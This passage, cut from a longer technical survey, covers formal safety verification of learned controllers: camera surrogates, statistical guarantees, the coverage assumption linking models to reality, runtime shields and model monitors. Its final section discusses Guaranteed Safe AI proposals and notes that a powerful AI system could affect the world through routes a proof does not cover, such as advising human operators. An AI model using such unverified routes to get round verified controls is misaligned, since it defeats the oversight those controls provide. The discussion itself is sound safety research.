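| Colour | 20 | World model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

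The new procedure resolved the entire grayscale task, including the 38 percent of cells that earlier work had left open. Working backwards accounted for 3,774 of the 6,536 proofs. This result still uses the older GAN and its narrow range of latent values, which have no physical meaning; only the colour result uses the sun height.

In the colour task, the procedure resolved just over 80 percent of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells, and the team estimates that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

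Some of the failures are collisions that no policy could prevent. At full braking, the car slows by about 7.9 metres per second every second, so from speed v it needs about v²/15.9 metres to stop. In roughly 32 percent of the starting region, that is more than the distance available. This probably explains most of the 35 percent of cells with failures. Some starts in those cells may still be safe, because a single failure marks the whole cell.

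The conflict between accuracy and simplicity also affects the policy. The original colour policy estimates distance with an attention network, whose outputs are hard to bound, so the team replaced it with a simpler convolutional network. In a separate test with about ten GPU-hours for each network, they proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network estimated distance more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the convolutional network.

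All of these proofs concern the surrogate. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their model on simulated frames and state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces. They also do not rule out rounding errors in the program that calculates the bounds.

### Statistical guarantees for images

If nobody can prove a limit on the perception error, one can estimate how often the error exceeds it. Suppose the corridor agent's estimate is within 1 unit of the true position in all of 3,000 independent test images. By the rule of three, one can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.1 percent of such images cause a larger error. The agent can fail only after a larger error, so

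P(failure within H steps) ≤ 0.001 · H.

At 20 images per second, this bound reaches 100 percent after 50 seconds. It also assumes that at every step the agent sees the same mix of images as in the test. An agent that spends most of its time near the wall may see a different mix.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, use statistics only for the starting states. They draw N starts at random and try to prove, for each one, that the agent stays safe for K steps whatever image the surrogate produces. If they succeed for a share v of the starts, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new random start is safe is at least

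v − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

If all of 1,000 starts pass, the formula gives a pass rate of at least 95.7 percent at 95 percent confidence. The rule of three would give 99.7 percent, but it applies only when every start passes. The guarantee is *semi-probabilistic* because it covers the worst case over images but only a random sample of starts. Ma and colleagues also train policies to keep the calculated bounds narrow. They tested the approach on simulated landing and lane following and on a small physical car.

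To connect the surrogate g with the real camera h, they assume that for every state s and condition ω there is some z with

‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

The verifier then allows for an extra error of ε around every generated image. Under this assumption, the guarantee applies to the real camera, which is not true of any other learned surrogate. But ε is the maximum, over all possible real images, of the distance that Katz and colleagues measured on their training images. No finite set of images can establish that maximum.

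ε may also have to be large. The colour world model's typical pixel error on unseen frames was about 12 percent of the full brightness range. If ε limits the error of each pixel, it would have to be at least about that big for this model, and letting every pixel vary that much would probably make the bounds too loose to prove anything.

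## How far a proof about a model holds in the real environment

A verifier proves that a policy is safe in a model. Carrying that result over to a real car or drone takes an argument in three steps:

1. In the model, no trajectory from an allowed start reaches an unsafe state.
2. Everything the real system can do is also possible in the model.
3. Therefore the real system never reaches an unsafe state.

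The reasoning is valid, but the verifier proves only step 1. Step 2, the *coverage assumption*, is a claim about the physical world, and someone has to support it with measurements, physical knowledge or both. The limit ε that linked generated images to a real camera in the previous section is an example.

### What coverage requires

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, write the assumption as a formula. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the true probability of each next state, and let P#(s, a) be the set of next states that the model allows. Coverage then means

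supp P(· | s, a) ⊆ P#(s, a) for every state s and action a,

where supp P(· | s, a) is the set of next states that can really occur. Anderson and colleagues assume that P# is available as a formula and note that the way to obtain it depends on the problem.

The state variables also have to describe the real situation correctly. Suppose x in the corridor is the position of the agent's centre and the agent is 1 unit wide, so its front edge touches the wall when x is 9.5. With pushes of up to 1 unit, the agent can get from 7.9 to 9.9, so it can hit the wall even though the proof that x stays below 10 is correct and every push stays within its limit.

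The formula is stricter than the proof requires, because coverage only has to hold for states inside the inductive invariant and for the actions the policy takes there. If the original corridor agent always starts at exactly 0, it visits only the whole numbers from 0 to 8, which form an invariant. The slick patch between 3.2 and 3.201 then doesn't invalidate the proof, even though the model's formula x + a is wrong there.

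### How coverage fails on a road

In the earlier example from the highway model of Prebet and colleagues, both cars travel at 30 metres per second. The agent's car can always brake at 5 m/s², and the car in front brakes at up to 8 m/s². A gap of more than 33.75 metres is then enough to avoid a collision. Several ordinary events would make these assumptions false.

If worn brake pads reduce the agent's braking to 4 m/s², its stopping distance grows from 90 to 112.5 metres, and it needs a gap of 56.25 metres. An agent that starts 40 metres behind the car ahead can then crash even though it meets the condition of the proof.

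Other road users do things the model leaves out. The model has a single lane, so the car in front is always the same one. On a real motorway, another car can pull in 20 metres ahead and brake hard, and then no policy can prevent a collision. When Prebet and colleagues checked their second network, they also assumed that the car in front, and every car beyond it, is slower than the next one ahead. The opposite is usually true when traffic ahead is slowing down. The car in front may then hit the car ahead of it and stop far more abruptly than it could by braking.

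A proof for dry roads also doesn't cover rain, which lengthens the stopping distance of both cars. Sometimes the model omits a variable, such as the reference speed that made a "braking" car accelerate in the highway simulator.

### Whether good enough models exist

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues considered it reasonable to assume that the dynamics are known, because engineers have equations for most real robots. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues lists model mismatch, disturbances and changing environments among the field's open problems. It also leaves open whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to the closed loop or to a whole set of possible environments.

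These positions conflict less than they seem to, because engineers can have equations for a robot that don't cover everything it may do. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives equations for a drone that flies in a vertical plane. Their only constants are gravity and the drone's mass, length and moment of inertia, and they leave out wind, a weakening battery and a chipped propeller. The equations may be good enough in a closed hall but badly wrong outdoors on a windy day.

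Adding every missing effect to the model is rarely practical. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, point out that highly accurate physical models are expensive to develop and often impossible to verify in practice. They consider some mismatch between model and reality inevitable for machines that operate in open environments.

Prebet and colleagues found mismatches even between their model and a simulator. Besides the braking problem, the simulator sometimes produced speeds below zero or above the stated maximum. They treated the model as right and the simulator as wrong because a written specification supported the model. They add that the model can also be wrong, and that there may be no written specification.

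### Widening the model until it covers the measurements

The most direct way to support the claim that the model covers the real system is to measure the system and widen the model until it includes everything observed. Widening the model makes the proof harder, by an amount that depends on how it is widened.

Suppose rain can halve the braking of both cars, to 2.5 m/s² for the agent and 4 m/s² for the car in front. If the model gives each car its own range, it must allow for a wet road under the agent and a dry one under the other car. The required gap is then

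30²/(2 · 2.5) − 30²/(2 · 8) = 123.75 metres,

which is more than four seconds of driving. If the model instead has one variable for the grip of the road, which affects both cars equally, the worst case is

30²/(2 · 2.5) − 30²/(2 · 4) = 67.5 metres.

Both models cover a road that is equally wet everywhere. The wider one also covers a patch of ice under the agent alone, as long as the agent can still brake at 2.5 m/s² or more.

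Measurements alone cannot establish a limit. Suppose someone records n moves in the corridor and sets w, the limit on the push, to the largest push recorded. If the pushes are independent and conditions stay the same, each of the n + 1 pushes up to and including the next one is equally likely to be the largest. The next push therefore exceeds w with probability

1/(n + 1).

After 1,000 recorded moves, that is about one in a thousand. An agent that makes ten moves per second would encounter such a push about once every 100 seconds on average.

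A safety margin makes this less likely, and a physical reason for the limit is even better. For example, a car cannot brake harder than the grip of its tyres allows. Measurements inside the model, however many there are, cannot prove coverage for untested conditions, so step 2 has the same weakness as a clean test record. But one measurement outside the model is enough to refute coverage, and since every move tests coverage, a violation may show up long before any run ends in failure.

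### Proofs about learned dynamics

Wu and colleagues ran their proofs on learned dynamics for five driving and drone tasks. They had equations for these tasks but replaced them with fitted ReLU networks with two layers of 6 to 16 units each. α,β-CROWN could then bound the policy and dynamics as one large network.

They also trained the policy so that the verifier would succeed. Training starts with a horizon of one step, then extends it to two steps, and so on. At each stage, the verifier finds the starting regions it can't prove safe, and further training adjusts the policy to keep the calculated bounds away from the unsafe states. Regions that came close to failing at earlier stages stay in the training set so that the policy doesn't become less safe there. If the verifier still can't prove some starting regions safe, those regions get a separately tuned policy, and the agent chooses its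 policy according to where it starts.

| Task | State variables | Steps proved safe | Best result of six other training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 |

The proof for the three-dimensional drone covers 3 percent of a 500-step attempt, or 0.3 seconds of flight. Wu and colleagues tested the rest by sampling ten million starts for each task and found no failures. In lane following, the agent with the safety proof earned an average reward of 214, compared with 383 for the best other method.

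The guarantee covers the trained policy together with the learned dynamics. Wu and colleagues justify these dynamics by noting that ReLU networks can represent many systems exactly or approximately, but they do not bound the error in their five tasks, so the proof does not carry over to the original equations, let alone to the real environment.

Small errors matter because they can accumulate. Suppose each prediction is wrong by at most ε, and two nearby trajectories of the real closed loop move apart by at most a factor L per step. If eₜ is the distance between the predicted and the true state after t steps, then

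eₜ₊₁ ≤ L · eₜ + ε, and so e_K ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)).

For example, with ε = 0.001 and L = 1.1, the limit on the error is 0.03 after 15 steps and 1.16 after 50, while the moving obstacles in these tasks are only 0.1 units across. If the policy instead brings trajectories closer together, with L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.01. A stabilising policy therefore makes the proof less sensitive to an inaccurate model.

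As with the approximate formulas described earlier, a verifier can add a disturbance of up to ε to every prediction, provided that ε bounds the prediction error everywhere the agent can reach. If the equations are known, a verifier can prove this bound by comparing the network with them. The bound still doesn't cover the difference between the equations and the drone.

Without equations, ε has to come from recordings, and the errors between recorded points can be larger than any recorded error. A smoothness assumption can bound those errors, as it did for the corridor, but only if the recordings are close together. For a system with 12 state variables, a grid with 100 values for each would need 10²⁴ recordings.

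### Checking actions while the system runs

A designer can also leave part of the work until the agent is running. One kind of program, often called a shield, checks each action before the agent takes it. Anderson and colleagues combine a neural network f with a simple policy g that has a proven inductive invariant φ. In state s, the agent follows the rule

if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, do f(s); otherwise do g(s).

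In the corridor with pushes of up to 1 unit, φ is [0, 10) and g can be the original policy. If the network selects a forward move from 7.9, the next position is between 7.9 and 9.9, which is inside φ, so the move is allowed. If it selects a forward move from 8.5, the next position could be as high as 10.5, which is outside φ, so g takes over and moves the agent back, keeping it in φ.

Nobody has to verify the network, because the check covers one state and one action at a time. The network can therefore keep learning without a new proof. Anderson and colleagues also use the trained network to update g. They train the network while the current g protects it, then look for a better simple policy that imitates the network, and prove that policy safe before using it. A person has to supply the first g and its invariant.

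Prebet and colleagues tested two such methods on the network that had crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs behind a hard-braking car. The first, VeriPhy, replaces any action that fails the check with one from a fallback controller, which brakes when the agent is behind the other car. The second, Fulton and Platzer's *Justified Speculative Control*, picks the network's highest-rated action among those that pass. With either method, there were no crashes in 1,000 runs, and the average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

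### Checking whether reality still fits the model

A shield relies on the coverage assumption. If the floor pushes harder than P# allows, an action that passed the shield's check can still carry the agent into the wall. Justified Speculative Control therefore also includes a *model monitor*, which compares what just happened with what the model allows.

For a car with constant acceleration A, speed v and position p, the monitor checks whether, after time t,

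v′ = v + At and p′ = p + vt + At²/2.

A car that starts at 10 metres per second and accelerates at 2 m/s² should travel 11 metres in one second and reach 12 metres per second. If it has covered only 10 metres, the observation does not match the model. Sensors are never exact, so a practical monitor needs a tolerance, and the proof has to allow for it.

As long as the last step fits the model, the agent chooses only among actions proven safe. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent never reaches an unsafe state if the environment always behaves as modelled. When a step doesn't fit, the agent may try any action, because the list of safe actions came from a model that was wrong. A designer could instead require a fallback action, such as braking. But the proof that the fallback is safe also relies on a model, and braking would work poorly if the brakes were failing.

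Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a small cruise-control task, in which the agent can brake, accelerate or keep its speed relative to the car in front. They trained agents with and without the method for 100,000 steps, then ran each from every starting state where a crash was avoidable. In a second experiment, the simulator had a 5 percent chance of moving the car 2 units closer to the one in front, which the model does not allow for.

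| Environment | Training | Starts that end in a crash | Starts that fall behind | Starts that follow steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | Justified Speculative Control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With faults | Justified Speculative Control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With faults | Ordinary | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The method prevented every crash where the theorem applies and nearly all crashes elsewhere. Most of this safety came from the agent staying far behind the car in front, which it lost from 96 percent of the starts. According to the paper's text, the agent lost the car less often than with ordinary training, but in the paper's own numbers these losses are more than five times as common.

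The number of starts that ended in a crash rose to 18 at a fault probability of 25 percent and to 41 at 50 percent. A variant that rewards the agent for returning to situations that fit the model reduced these numbers to 16 and 34, but the difference is too small to be convincing.

This kind of monitor works best when the environment changes gradually. Suppose the corridor's floor wears smooth, so that each forward move gets 0.01 units longer every day. An alarm set to go off at any push above 0.5 units will do so after about fifty days. The proof covers pushes of up to 1 unit, so it still holds then, and there are about fifty more days to repair the floor. On the slick patch, by contrast, the first move that violates the model also hits the wall, so the alarm comes too late.

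False alarms are the opposite problem. In the highway study, the simulator differed from the model so often that the monitor would have switched off the shield in most situations. Prebet and colleagues replaced the monitor with a looser check of whether the current state was inside the invariant, and they also loosened the speed limits in that check. Since the simulator did not behave as modelled, the theorem does not explain the absence of crashes there. The 1,000 test runs without a crash limit the failure rate to about 0.3 percent by the rule of three.

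### Extending the argument to general AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes proofs of this kind for AI systems in general, including ones far more capable than a cruise-control agent. In its framework, a world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may also be a limit on the probability of harm.

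The proposal grades world models by how much people can rely on them. At the lowest grade there is no explicit model, only the assumptions in the training data. Above that come trained simulators whose workings nobody can inspect, then models that human experts have audited, and then models proven to correctly simplify the laws of physics. At the highest grade, the safety claim holds in every possible world, so it needs no particular model. In effect, the grades rank how well someone can support the claim that the model covers the real environment.

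One argument for the proposal is that a low failure rate in tests is not enough for a very capable system, because it may face situations that nobody has tried and a single failure could be irreversible. Another is that a proof makes the assumptions explicit, so people can examine them one by one. The highway study is a small example. Prebet and colleagues had stated precisely what "brake" was supposed to do, so they noticed that it could make a car accelerate.

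The main difficulty is the coverage assumption. A general AI system can write text, run code and spend money, and the consequences depend on how people respond. If the world model allows every conceivable response, almost no action can be proved safe, just as no corridor policy is safe against unlimited pushes. If the model excludes some responses, someone has to show that they will never happen, and no physical law rules them out. The safety specification is also hard to write, since "harm to people" is much less precise than "x is 10 or more".

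Optimisation can make a flawed model more dangerous, since a search for the best plan will tend to find plans that look good only because the model is wrong. In the highway study, the model did not match the simulator, even though the road had a single lane and anyone could read the simulator's code.

Supporters can answer that the proof need not cover everything a general system might do. For example, people could use a powerful AI system to design a controller for a power grid and then verify only the controller. Its state would consist of quantities such as voltages and loads, which engineers can measure and describe with equations. The system that designed it could remain unverified, since a sound verifier would reject an unsafe design wherever it came from.

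This answer works only if the verified controller is the designer's sole route to the outside world. A system that also advises the grid's operators can affect the grid through them, and the proof does not cover that advice. Closing such routes protects people from that system but gives up much of what makes a general system useful. For a general assistant that talks freely with people, the proposal would need a trustworthy model of how they respond, but the largest physical systems in the verification competitions described earlier have only twelve state variables.
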